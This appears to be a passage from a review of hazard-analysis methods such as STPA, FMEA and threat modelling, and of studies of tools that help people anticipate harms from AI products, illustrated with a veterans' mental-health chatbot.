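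The distress score could mislead the clinic in much the same way. The unsafe control action is that the scheduling clerk moves a veteran's appointment back while his condition is getting worse. It could happen like this:

1. A veteran talks to the chatbot most nights. The conversation calms him, and at the end he rates his distress at 3 out of 10. By the following afternoon it is back to 8.
2. The app correctly records the 3 and shows it to the clinic.
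3. The clinic has a rule that veterans with higher scores get earlier appointments. The clerk sees a month of low scores, concludes that he is coping, and moves his appointment back three weeks.
4. The veteran takes the delay as a sign that the clinic does not consider him ill. He stops mentioning his bad afternoons, and his condition gets worse.

The harm occurs without any component failing. The chatbot comforted the veteran, he answered truthfully, the app stored his answers accurately, and the clerk followed a rule that looks fair. The harm comes from using a measure of how people feel just after a chat to decide how long they can wait. If the chatbot gets better at calming people, some of them may have to wait longer.

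An experienced team could find this with FMEA by listing "the score does not reflect the veteran's condition" as a failure mode. But the FMEA form directs attention to malfunctions, and this function works. With STPA, the team has to ask what the clerk needs to know before moving an appointment and whether the feedback provides it.

The scenario also suggests remedies. The app could ask about distress at different times of day. The clinic could forbid staff to postpone an appointment on the basis of chat data, and have a nurse speak to the veteran before anyone moves it. The clinic's rule would help more than the extra questions, because it still works if the veteran stops using the app. Improving the chatbot's replies would not solve the problem.

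Newcomers to STPA can get stuck at this stage because an unsafe action can happen in many ways. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, which should also help reviewers spot gaps.

### What hazard analysis leaves to judgement

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. The team therefore doesn't have to invent probabilities for a system that nobody has used yet, but it is left with a long list in no obvious order. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to, but many of the chatbot's scenarios lead to the same loss, the death of a veteran. To rank those, the team will need another criterion, such as how easily it can remove each one.

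The analysis also depends on where the team draws the boundary of the system. If the boundary includes only the app and the language model, the team will leave out the scheduling clerk and miss the harm from the distress score. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. A software supplier working alone could reasonably leave out the clinic's appointment rules, which it cannot change. The VA can change them, so it should lead the analysis.

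Opinions differ on how much AI developers should prioritise STPA. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from other industries that might help companies assess catastrophic risks from AI. They excluded techniques originally developed for assessing hardware reliability, and FMEA is not among the ten they selected. They included STPA but only "encouraged" its use, while they "strongly recommended" simpler tools such as risk matrices, which rank risks by likelihood and consequence. Because they focused on catastrophic risks, their ranking may not suit other cases, such as a chatbot in a clinic.

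The VA's team probably cannot carry out both methods in full. It could draw the control structure in an afternoon with a nurse, a scheduling clerk and someone from the crisis line. It could then apply STPA to the few control actions that could lead to a death, followed by FMEA on the functions those actions depend on, such as recognising a disclosure. The clerk should be there from the start, because the engineers may not know that the clinic uses the distress score to set appointments.

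## Experiments on whether the methods help people find harms

A team that has filled in an ethical matrix or a threat model cannot tell whether it would have thought of the same harms anyway. Experiments test this by comparing people who use different methods, or the same people before and after they use one. The pre-mortem experiments used plans for an epidemic, a password change and a torpedo. For AI products, the main experiments test software in which a language model suggests harms. Older methods, such as Microsoft's harms modelling and the ethical matrix, serve as the baseline or give the software its structure.

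### Farsight: suggesting harms while people build

People can now build an AI application by writing a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language for a general-purpose model. Many give little thought to who the application could hurt. For *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote such prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts.

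The researchers then built Farsight, a tool that works inside the program where people write their prompts. It has three parts:

- A warning symbol compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures, and becomes more prominent when several of them resemble it.
- A sidebar shows the headlines of those reports and some possible uses of the application, each with a possible harm. PaLM 2, a Google language model, writes the uses and harms.
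- A larger window draws a tree that leads from the application to its uses, then to the stakeholders in each use, then to the harms each stakeholder could suffer. The user can edit, delete and add entries.

A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

To test both versions, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 other Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each took part in three or four exercises in which they listed who an AI feature could harm and how.

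| Exercise | AI feature | Help available | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Detector of toxic language | Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide | 25 minutes |
| 3 | Article summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 4 (28 people only) | Maths tutor | The guide for those who had used either version of Farsight, and one of the two versions for those who had used the guide | 25 minutes |

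The researchers randomly assigned seven people to each of six conditions, subject to how long each person was available. The condition determined which kind of help a person had in the second exercise and whether they did the fourth exercise. Fourteen people used each kind of help.

The written guide combined the steps and questions from Microsoft's harms modelling with the harm types that Shelby and colleagues had drawn from the research literature. The trial is therefore also one of the few tests of those two resources, at least as a long document that people read on their own.

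### More harms, named without help

The first and third exercises are the most informative, because people had no help in them and the two features were similar. On average, people named 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before, 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite, and 0.14 fewer after using the guide.

Practice alone cannot explain the gains, since the people with the guide had just as much practice. But Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, and did not compare the groups with each other. A clear rise in one group and none in another does not prove that the two groups differ. The groups probably do differ, because the gap is two and a half to three harms, and the effect sizes imply that individual gains in the two Farsight groups had a standard deviation of only about two.

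The reason the guide did so badly is less clear. Three people named noticeably fewer harms after using it, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it had tired them. If so, the result reflects the strain of reading a dense document in 25 minutes more than the value of harms modelling as a team might practise it over several weeks.

The guide also changed how people searched, though it did not lengthen their lists. In the first exercise, most participants started from the ways the feature could fail, much as an engineer does in FMEA. With each of the three kinds of help, more of them started from who would use the feature and for what, and more considered indirect stakeholders. The full version of Farsight had the largest effect on both. One user described moving from an engineering view to "thinking more about people who were actually using the product".

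The gain in harms people found unaided was larger with Farsight Lite, although Wang and colleagues write that the full version outperformed it on every measure. With 14 people in each group, a gap of about half a harm is too small to rank the two versions. The tree may still be worth having for its effect on indirect stakeholders, because Farsight Lite showed only one direct stakeholder for each use.

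While using the tools, people listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This comparison favours Farsight because its users could export harms that PaLM 2 had written, keep those they agreed with and would report to colleagues, and submit them as part of their list. The total therefore partly measures how many suggestions people were willing to accept. A team using Farsight would still end up with a longer list, which matters in practice, but the result does not show that people had become better at thinking of harms.

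The third exercise came immediately after the second, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. The participants also all worked for one technology company and had experience writing prompts. A nurse on the VA's team might gain more from such a tool because she has never thought about how language models fail, or less because she already thinks about patients first.

### When raters disagree about severity

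Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms that participants had submitted. Each harm received ratings from three of them for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. The raters did not know which tool, if any, the participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly after participants used any of the tools, and did not differ significantly between tools during use. Wang and colleagues conclude that participants named more harms and that the quality stayed the same.

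This conclusion is only as good as the ratings, and the raters hardly agreed with each other. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For example, if two raters would agree on half the harms by chance, a kappa of 0.14 means they agree on 57 per cent.

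Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which statisticians call "slight" agreement. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3, and its severity as 1, 3 and 4.

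The ratings were so noisy that they would probably not have shown whether the extra harms people named after using Farsight were more or less serious than the ones they thought of first. It is safer to conclude that people named more harms after using Farsight, but that the trial could not establish the quality of those harms.

Averaging over more raters would give more stable results, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They think raters disagree because their knowledge and experience differ. For example, someone who has worked in a newsroom may know how a wrong summary can hurt a reporter's reputation. They suggest that the raters include people the application could affect, but they lacked the time and resources to do this.

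Some participants disagreed about what counts as a harm. One suggested harm of the maths tutor was that students without the app might feel left behind. Several people thought this important, while others objected that an AI feature cannot harm those who do not use it. By that reasoning, a caller who waits longer for the crisis line because of the veterans' chatbot would not count as harmed.

The disagreement also affects harms modelling and FMEA, since both require a team to rate severity. If specialists disagree this much about an article summariser, the VA's team should not rely on one engineer's score for a missed disclosure of suicidal intent. Several people, including a counsellor and a former patient, could rate each harm separately and write down their scores before discussing them. If one person rates a harm 2 and another rates it 9, they should discuss the difference, because one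 may know something the other does not.

### AHA!: filling in an ethical matrix automatically

Farsight helps one person think of harms, whereas *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to produce the list using a language model and paid strangers. The tool, whose name stands for "Anticipating Harms of AI", builds an ethical matrix from a short description of a system. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, suggests the stakeholders for the rows. The columns are ways the system could go wrong, such as accepting someone it should have rejected, or the reverse.

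For each cell, the program generates a short scenario addressed to "you", the stakeholder, which stops at the words "you may be harmed because". People recruited online and GPT-3 then complete the sentence. For the veterans' chatbot, a scenario might be that you ring a crisis line after the chatbot has sent it hundreds of veterans who were in no danger. A reader could say what might happen next without knowing anything about language models.

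Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five systems. Two decided on job applications and loans, two detected toxic language in employees' messages and on social media, and one diagnosed disease. The 98 online workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 answers. The researchers judged only 7 per cent of them not meaningful, usually because they made no sense.

The bar for a meaningful answer was low. An answer had to make sense, describe a harm and be relevant to the system, but the harm could be unlikely or trivial. The researchers had also replaced about 40 per cent of the workers' answers already because of signs of spam or inattention. The share of answers rated meaningful shows that most of the final answers were usable as raw material, but not that a team would want to act on them.

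The researchers' other main measure was the variety of harms. They sorted the answers into more than 50 specific types, such as lost privacy or damaged relationships, and counted how many different types each source found for each stakeholder.

| System | People alone | GPT-3 alone | People and GPT-3 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of workplace messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Social media moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
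| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

People and GPT-3 did about equally well alone, and together they covered significantly more types of harm in all five cases. This may be because each notices what the other misses, which would be a reason for a team to use both.

### How much of the gain comes from asking twice as often?

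People gave three answers for each cell, and so did GPT-3. The combined figures therefore draw on six answers per cell, twice as many as the separate figures. Collecting twice as many answers will usually turn up more types of harm, even if they all come from a single source.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose GPT-3 could name 20 types of harm for a stakeholder, and each batch of answers had a 70 per cent chance of including any given type. One batch would contain 14 types on average, which is close to the real figure for workplace messages. Two batches would contain:

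20 × (1 − 0.3²) = 18.2

GPT-3 would then have reached 18.2 types without any people, compared with the 19.2 that people and GPT-3 found together. If it could name 30 types and still found 14 in each batch, two batches would contain about 21.5, so a second batch would have added more than people did. These numbers are only illustrative, because real types of harm are not all equally likely to come up, but they show that extra answers could account for most or all of the gain.

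People and GPT-3 also named a significantly different mix of harms in four of the five cases. Overall, people mentioned more damage to reputations, legal trouble and demeaning treatment of groups, while GPT-3 mentioned more poor service, lost opportunities and damage to well-being. This difference probably explains some of the gain in variety. To find out how much, Buçinca and colleagues would have needed to compare three answers from each source with six from people alone and six from GPT-3 alone.

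The type of error in the scenario also affected the answers. They included more harms to how people see social groups when the system for monitoring workplace messages missed toxic language, and more lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly accused someone. A team that considers only one type of error will therefore get an unbalanced list of harms. Describing repeated errors instead of a single one made no significant difference, possibly because the wording hardly changed.

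Every column describes a malfunction, so the tool would have missed the problem with the distress score, which arose while the system worked as designed. A team could add a column for such cases, but it would first have to realise that a system can do harm without malfunctioning.

### Privy: better answers instead of more of them

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, avoided the problem of counting by asking every participant for the same number of risks. They asked 24 practitioners, none of them privacy experts, to each assess a planned product, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that chooses the audience for a post. Each person had 25 minutes to name the three privacy risks that mattered most, and another 15 to propose remedies.

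Half of the participants used software in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, suggested uses and risks, then asked questions to prompt ideas for remedies. The other half followed the same steps in a document without any AI. Thirteen privacy experts then reviewed the results without knowing which version produced them. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6 where 4 means "slightly agree", were as follows.

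| Statement | With GPT-4.1 | Document only |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The version with the model did significantly better on these and all the other measures. This suggests that a language model can help people choose more important risks as well as more risks, which partly fills the gap Farsight left.

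The comparison is imperfect because one group had an interactive website and the other had a document, so the format differed as well as the suggestions. Participants could also use the model's text unchanged, and language models write fluently. Experts may have given some credit for good wording, since the statistical effect was largest for clarity among the four ratings of the risks. Still, it is hard to believe that wording explains a whole point on the relevance scale.

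As in the second exercise of the Farsight trial, people had access to the tool while they did the work, so the result shows what a person and a model can do together, but not what the person has learned.

Participants were poor judges of their own results. They rated their plans as effective for 78 per cent of the risks, but the experts' average effectiveness rating across both groups was 3.86, just below "slightly agree". The two groups also found their versions equally useful and easy to use, even though the experts saw a clear difference in quality. A company that surveys its staff about a new harm-finding tool would therefore learn very little about whether it works.

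### ECHO: choosing harms from a list

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (December 2025, since revised) studied which harms people associate with different flaws in an AI system. They wrote scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring, each with one of five flaws, such as training data that leave out part of the population. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 students read two scenarios each. For each question, they chose up to two harms from a list based on the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, so they did not have to think of harms themselves. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers added its answers to the students'.

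The most common answers are plausible but unsurprising. Students mostly chose damage to health and well-being for patients, and lost opportunities for job applicants. The evidence is weaker for the finer patterns, which were the main point of the study. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harms varied with the flaw for eight combinations of system and stakeholder. One result was strong (p = 0.001). Four others had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, and counted as significant only because the researchers had set a lenient threshold of 0.10. Each scenario had only about 16 responses, spread over as many as nine options.

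For the five combinations that passed, Tantalaki and colleagues looked for pairs of flaw and harm that came up more often than expected, and found 23 among 205 possible pairs. At their threshold, about ten would appear by chance if the flaw made no difference. Two of the 23 involve technology-facilitated violence, which some students chose for scenarios that did not depict any. Tantalaki and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory and list most of these weaknesses themselves.

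ECHO could help a team decide which flaw to investigate first, but it cannot help them find a harm that is missing from the list. The list left out harms to society and institutions because the researchers found them too diffuse to trace to particular technical decisions. For the chatbot, the list would omit the possibility that the VA cuts in-person counselling because the app is popular. The study also had no group that used another method, so it cannot show whether people find harms more easily with ECHO than without it.

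### Harms named by laypeople

Two other studies let members of the public describe harms in their own words. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited to include a range of ethnic groups and ages. Each person thought of tasks that a present or future AI system could do, and picked the one that AI would change most. They then described what would happen if the system failed at that task and if someone misused it. Finally, they described who would gain and who would lose if nobody ever developed this use of AI.

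The answers included harms that complement experts' lists, such as growing distrust of AI and of institutions. The question about not developing the system was also useful, because whether people wanted a use of AI was more closely related to how good or bad they thought it would be to go without it than to the effects they expected from developing it. The VA's team should therefore say what the alternative is whenever it asks people about the app.

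Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story about the effects of personal chatbots, with a setting, characters and a plot. Each story had to be at least 1,000 characters long, and the writers of the best tenth received an extra two dollars. Afterwards, participants explained why the effects in their stories mattered to them. The stories covered both good and bad effects, which varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The researchers had previously used the method for AI in journalism, in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023).

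Writing a story about a harm requires people to explain how it comes about, which ticking "loneliness" on a form does not. A former patient who writes about a bad month with the app might mention that he stopped going to his Tuesday group because he could talk to the chatbot at home. The VA's team could then check during the pilot whether patients stop going to their groups.

Both studies show that laypeople can name harms, including some missing from experts' lists. Neither had a comparison group, so they do not show that a survey or a story brings out more harms than an ordinary interview would. Both recruited participants within one country, and Mun and colleagues used an online panel. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) warns that claims about representative samples can make surveys on AI look more rigorous than they are. A panel with the right mix of ages and ethnic groups may still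 include nobody with relevant experience, such as having waited months for a counsellor.

Mun and colleagues' work also suggests that people agree more readily on the type of a harm than on its severity. The researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers by hand and had GPT-4 sort the rest. They found moderate to substantial agreement between GPT-4's choices and their own, well above the slight agreement on severity in the Farsight trial. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but such a difference would help to explain why researchers so often count types of harm instead of weighing them.

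### From thinking up harms to reviewing them

Software can produce hundreds of possible harms, but people still have to read them. Buçinca and colleagues asked nine people who work on or study responsible AI to think of harms on their own, then showed them the harms their tool had produced. All nine found sensible harms that they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten social media moderators, despite knowing how stressful their work is. But several worried that the tool replaces imagining harms with sorting through a long and uneven list.

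The tool produced about 820 answers for each system. At one minute per answer, one reader would need nearly 14 hours to read them, before deciding what to do about any of them. Grouping similar answers would save time, but whoever does the grouping might merge an unusual harm with a familiar one.

More suggestions can also discourage people from acting. Farsight identifies harms without proposing remedies, and some users felt anxious or overwhelmed by problems they could not solve. One warned that people have an "empathy quota", so attention to one harm may leave less for more useful work. In the Privy study, a participant found even seven to twelve suggested risks a lot to keep in mind.

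Practitioners disagree about when a team should see the machine's suggestions. Some of the practitioners Buçinca and colleagues interviewed wanted teams to start with the suggestions, because product teams often have no training and do not know where to begin. Others wanted teams to think for themselves first, because they worried that staff would otherwise copy the list into an impact assessment and move on. Buçinca and colleagues agree with the second group and recommend the tool mainly as a later check. Some people in the Privy study thought for themselves first without being told to, because they did not want the suggestions to influence them.

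The second order seems better for a team that has the time. If the VA's team writes its own list first, it can see exactly what the software added, and the nurse's ideas will not get lost among 800 others. Writing the list also keeps people in practice, which matters when the software is wrong or unavailable. For a lone developer who would otherwise skip the exercise, starting with suggestions is surely better than nothing. None of these trials compared the two orders, although it would be easy to show half the teams the suggestions at the start and the other half after 20 minutes.

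Farsight also made some suggestions that seemed far-fetched. For example, it sometimes proposed that fraudsters might use the maths tutor to explain complicated investments to their victims. Some participants dismissed this as unrealistic, while others found it relevant. A few defended even implausible suggestions because they led to better ideas. A reviewer who deletes every odd suggestion will save time, but may lose the most useful ones.

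### Old models and newer trials

These experiments used old language models. OpenAI released GPT-3, which AHA! used, in 2020. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and GPT-4.1, the newest, from April 2025. Models available in late 2026 are far more capable. They would presumably write fewer nonsensical answers and tailor their suggestions better to the product, so the older trials probably understate what such tools can now do.

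Newer work has moved towards related tasks. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants looked for failures in the responses of an AI shopping agent, with and without AI assistance. Failures in existing responses are easier to check than predictions about a system that nobody has used. *RiskLens* (2026) builds on tools such as Farsight by ranking past incidents by their relevance to a planned product. Neither paper repeats the design that made the Farsight trial valuable, in which people search for harms on their own, then with a tool, and then on their own again.

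A better model could produce longer lists for people to read, and raters would still disagree about severity. The model's mistakes might also be harder to notice. A reviewer can quickly delete a garbled sentence from GPT-3 but needs much longer to dismiss a fluent, detailed account of an unlikely harm.

### What a count of harms can and cannot show

A count of the harms people name is most informative when the same people search twice under similar conditions, as in the first and third Farsight exercises. If they name three more harms the second time and a comparison group does not, the tool probably helped them search. This matters because a team is unlikely to prepare for a harm that nobody has mentioned.

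Totals are much less reliable for comparing different lists, because people divide harms differently. If late-night chats could disrupt a veteran's sleep, one team might count lost sleep, tiredness at work and a missed morning appointment as three harms, while another might count only "disrupted sleep". If the second team also notices that callers to the crisis line could wait longer, its list is more useful but still gets a lower score. Counting types of harm, as Buçinca and colleagues did, reduces this problem, although someone still has to decide where one type ends and another begins.

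Counting the harms a team names also doesn't show how many it missed. Nobody has a complete list of the harms that the veterans' chatbot could cause, so a team that names 30 cannot know whether it has found most of them or a tenth. Researchers could instead use a real product whose harms have since become known, as the torpedo experiment did with a historical case. For example, they could give teams the pre-launch plan for Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot, and see how many predict that it might recommend cutting calories. The participants must not already know what happened. If the test involves a language model, the case must also date from after the model's training, because a model trained on news reports about Tessa might simply repeat what happened.

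A team may name the right harm and still do nothing about it. These trials ended when participants handed in their lists or plans, and none followed a product through to launch. A more demanding experiment would check after three months which harms had led to a change in the design. If the VA's team named only eight harms but hired two more people for the crisis line as a result, it would have achieved more than a team that named 60 and acted on none of them.

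## Comparisons of one method with another

The VA's team will not have time for every method, so it needs to know what each one finds that the others miss. Side-by-side comparisons can help, but analysts usually apply only one method. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies; 49 used one method and 12 used two.

### FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image system

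In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system. They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. They then used each method to analyse three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters in a product, and a film-maker's use of that product to plan a video for a client. One researcher led all six analyses, and three co-authors commented on them.

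| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| All | 47 | 47 |

The two columns count different things, so the equal totals do not mean that the methods did equally well. The lists were also incomplete. For example, the researchers applied FMEA to only three of the seven steps in the film-maker's work.

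Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data could also remove new English words, a problem the researchers had not seen discussed before. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might be unable to get pictures of what they describe.

FMEA was especially thorough on individual steps, showing, for instance, that a filter for offensive requests might miss Arabic written in Latin letters. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them. In the arrangement the researchers assumed, the product team never saw the results from the other team's filters.

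STPA may be only part of the reason for this. The researchers had drawn both teams in the control structure, whereas their FMEA of the training data covered only six filtering steps. If they had added "hand over the requirements" as a seventh step, they would probably have noticed that the requirements could arrive late, since one row of the FMEA already listed a missing requirement as the cause of a failure. Still, analysts using STPA have to ask who controls what, so they are more likely to include the teams.

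Each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours with either method, not counting the workshops and interviews, so the study gives no reason to prefer one method for the time it takes. The study is also a weak test of which method finds more, because the same person led both analyses of each stage and could carry ideas from one to the other.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who know a particular process well should carry out FMEA, and people with an overview of the system should carry out STPA. They also suggest starting STPA earlier, because it is often harder to change how parts of a system interact than to change a single step.

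### PHASE: a hazard analysis adapted for AI

The comparison contributed to PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline based on STPA that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) present in *From Silos to Systems*. According to the guideline, STPA had offered a more structured way to find sources of harm, including those that arise from how a company organises its work. The researchers also applied STPA to two medical systems under development. One, in the Netherlands, would warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other, in Canada, would adjust insulin doses automatically for people with diabetes.

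PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but adapts each of them:

1. When the team lists losses, it considers injury and death, poor performance, and social harms such as lost privacy. It draws the system's boundaries around how people develop and use the model, because developers choose the data and design but cannot fully control what the model learns.
2. When it draws the control structure, it allows for components whose role changes. A sepsis alarm informs doctors if they are free to ignore it, but effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it.
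3. When it looks for unsafe control actions, it considers malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor coordination between teams.
4. When it writes loss scenarios, it considers how retraining, updates or wider use could change what the system does faster than anyone changes the safeguards.

For the veterans' chatbot, the second and fourth adaptations would be most useful. If the clinic requires its clerk to schedule appointments by distress score, the app effectively controls the waiting list, even if the VA describes it only as a source of support. If the supplier replaces the language model, the team should repeat the analysis as well as the tests.

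Rismani and colleagues describe four benefits of PHASE: analysts can examine the system as a whole, consider social harms, trace a harm to whoever could prevent it, and watch for new hazards as the system changes. To illustrate the first, they note that even if a sepsis model passes an audit for accuracy and fairness, a doctor could misread its alarm and miss the infection.

The researchers report these benefits after reflecting on their own three analyses. They also tried the guideline with graduate students and revised it, but they did not compare it with ordinary STPA, so the study cannot show whether a team would find more hazards with PHASE than with the original handbook. They acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback represents collaboration and social influence poorly, and that analysts can still leave out social factors. To reduce this risk, they suggest that several people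 with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

### Why a threat model cannot replace a hazard analysis

FMEA and STPA come from safety engineering, but AI developers have also borrowed methods from computer security. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the two fields address different problems. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming the world around it, while security engineers try to stop outside people and conditions from harming the system. A chatbot that keeps every conversation secret and resists every intruder could still harm a user, for example by leading a veteran to give up his appointment.

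In a hazard analysis, the team asks whether the chatbot's summary, even if accurate, could reach the counsellor too late or leave out something the counsellor needs. In a threat model, the team asks who might write to the chatbot in the veteran's name to make the summary false. A deadline for sending the summary would help prevent delays but not impersonation.

Khlaaf argues that a broad safety assessment can include threat modelling, because a threat can be a type of hazard, but that a threat model alone is a poor way to measure the harm a system might cause. The team still needs to do the threat modelling because attackers, unlike malfunctions, adapt to safeguards. Suppose an odd sequence of words makes the chatbot reveal part of another veteran's conversation, and ordinary users type it once in 100,000 conversations. An engineer might reasonably rate this failure as rare, but someone who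 learns the sequence could use it every night.

The distinction is less clear when the asset is a person. Carl, the controlling partner in the team's threat model, uses the system to harm the veteran and does not damage the system itself, so protecting her is largely safety work by Khlaaf's definitions. The team should include him in at least one of the documents, but it matters little which.

Khlaaf also thinks FMEA is unsuitable for AI. Engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause, such as a design flaw, and the remedy is to change the design. Khlaaf therefore recommends methods that examine the whole system, such as STPA.

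The text-to-image study, published five months later, suggests that Khlaaf's objection goes too far. The researchers found 22 failure modes in the preparation of training data, and 12 of them had clear social or ethical implications. The objection is stronger against the occurrence score, which can only be a judgement before launch. The VA's team can still use FMEA to list failures.

Khlaaf recommends that teams, whichever method they use, first define the conditions in which the system should work, which the car industry calls its operational design domain. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The definition also matters when comparing methods, because if one group of analysts assumes that a nurse reads the chats at weekends and another assumes that nobody does, their lists will differ even if they use the same method.

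### Five yardsticks for comparing methods

Researchers can compare methods by the number of harms they find, the harms that only one of them finds, the severity of those harms, the cost, and the decisions that change as a result. Different methods can do best on different measures, as a hospital study shows. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

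One group of five staff used HFMEA, a version of FMEA that the VA's patient safety centre developed for health care. A similar group used SWIFT, the Structured What If Technique, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step of a process went wrong. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service.

| Yardstick | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
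| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Risks with no match on the other list, even a partial one | 33 | 42 |
| Risks the group considered most important | 3 | 12 |
| Time | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Decisions changed | Not measured | Not measured |

The HFMEA group found more risks, but the SWIFT group found more than twice as many per hour. The comparison of speed is a little unfair to HFMEA, because that group also rated each risk and decided which ones needed further analysis.

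The risks that appear on only one list are the best guide to whether a second method is worth the time. The service would have missed 42 risks if it had used only SWIFT, and 33 if it had used only HFMEA.

The two groups' numbers of important risks are not comparable, because the facilitators told the SWIFT group to choose three. But none of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated highest had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. A service that chose SWIFT for its speed could have missed some of the risks it most needed to know about. The HFMEA group was not clearly better at judging importance, though, since it listed two of the three risks that the SWIFT group considered most important but did not rate them as high.

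The two groups contained different people, which may explain much of the difference. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and identified only a few of the same risks. Researchers would need several groups for each method to separate the effect of the method from that of the people.

### Using overlap to estimate what both methods missed

If two groups find mostly different harms, there are probably many more that neither has found. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If few animals in the second catch are marked, the population is probably large. Software engineers adopted this technique, known as capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections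 after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

Suppose one group finds 20 harms that the veterans' chatbot could cause, another finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second group found six of the first group's 20 harms, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the harms there are, its 15 harms are 30 per cent of the total, so the total is 50:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

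Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harms on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. The groups have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different harms, which leaves about 21 undiscovered. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With four harms in common, N would be 75, and with eight it would be about 38.

Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula that suits small samples better:

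N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the chatbot, this gives 47 instead of 50. For the warfarin service, they estimated about 190 risks in total, of which the two groups had found about 110.

To get this figure, they counted each partial match as half a match. In one partial match, one group had written that staff might not know about a patient's transport needs, while the other had written about special requirements in general. The estimate would have been about 150 if they had counted every partial match as a full one, and about 250 or more if they had counted none.

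Ecologists have a similar problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, explains that an error in reading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population estimate too high. Two groups listing harms can inflate their estimate in the same way if they describe the same harm in different words and nobody notices.

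### Why the estimate fails when groups share blind spots

The simple formula assumes that every harm is equally easy to find. Suppose a chatbot could cause 50 harms. Ten are so obvious that both groups find them, and each group has a one in ten chance of finding each of the other 40. On average, each group will list 14 harms, and just over ten will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 19, and the groups may conclude that they have nearly finished when they have missed more than 30.

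In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared estimates from several such formulas with the actual number of defects in documents that software inspectors had checked. These estimates also tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Comparing two lists is like having only two inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

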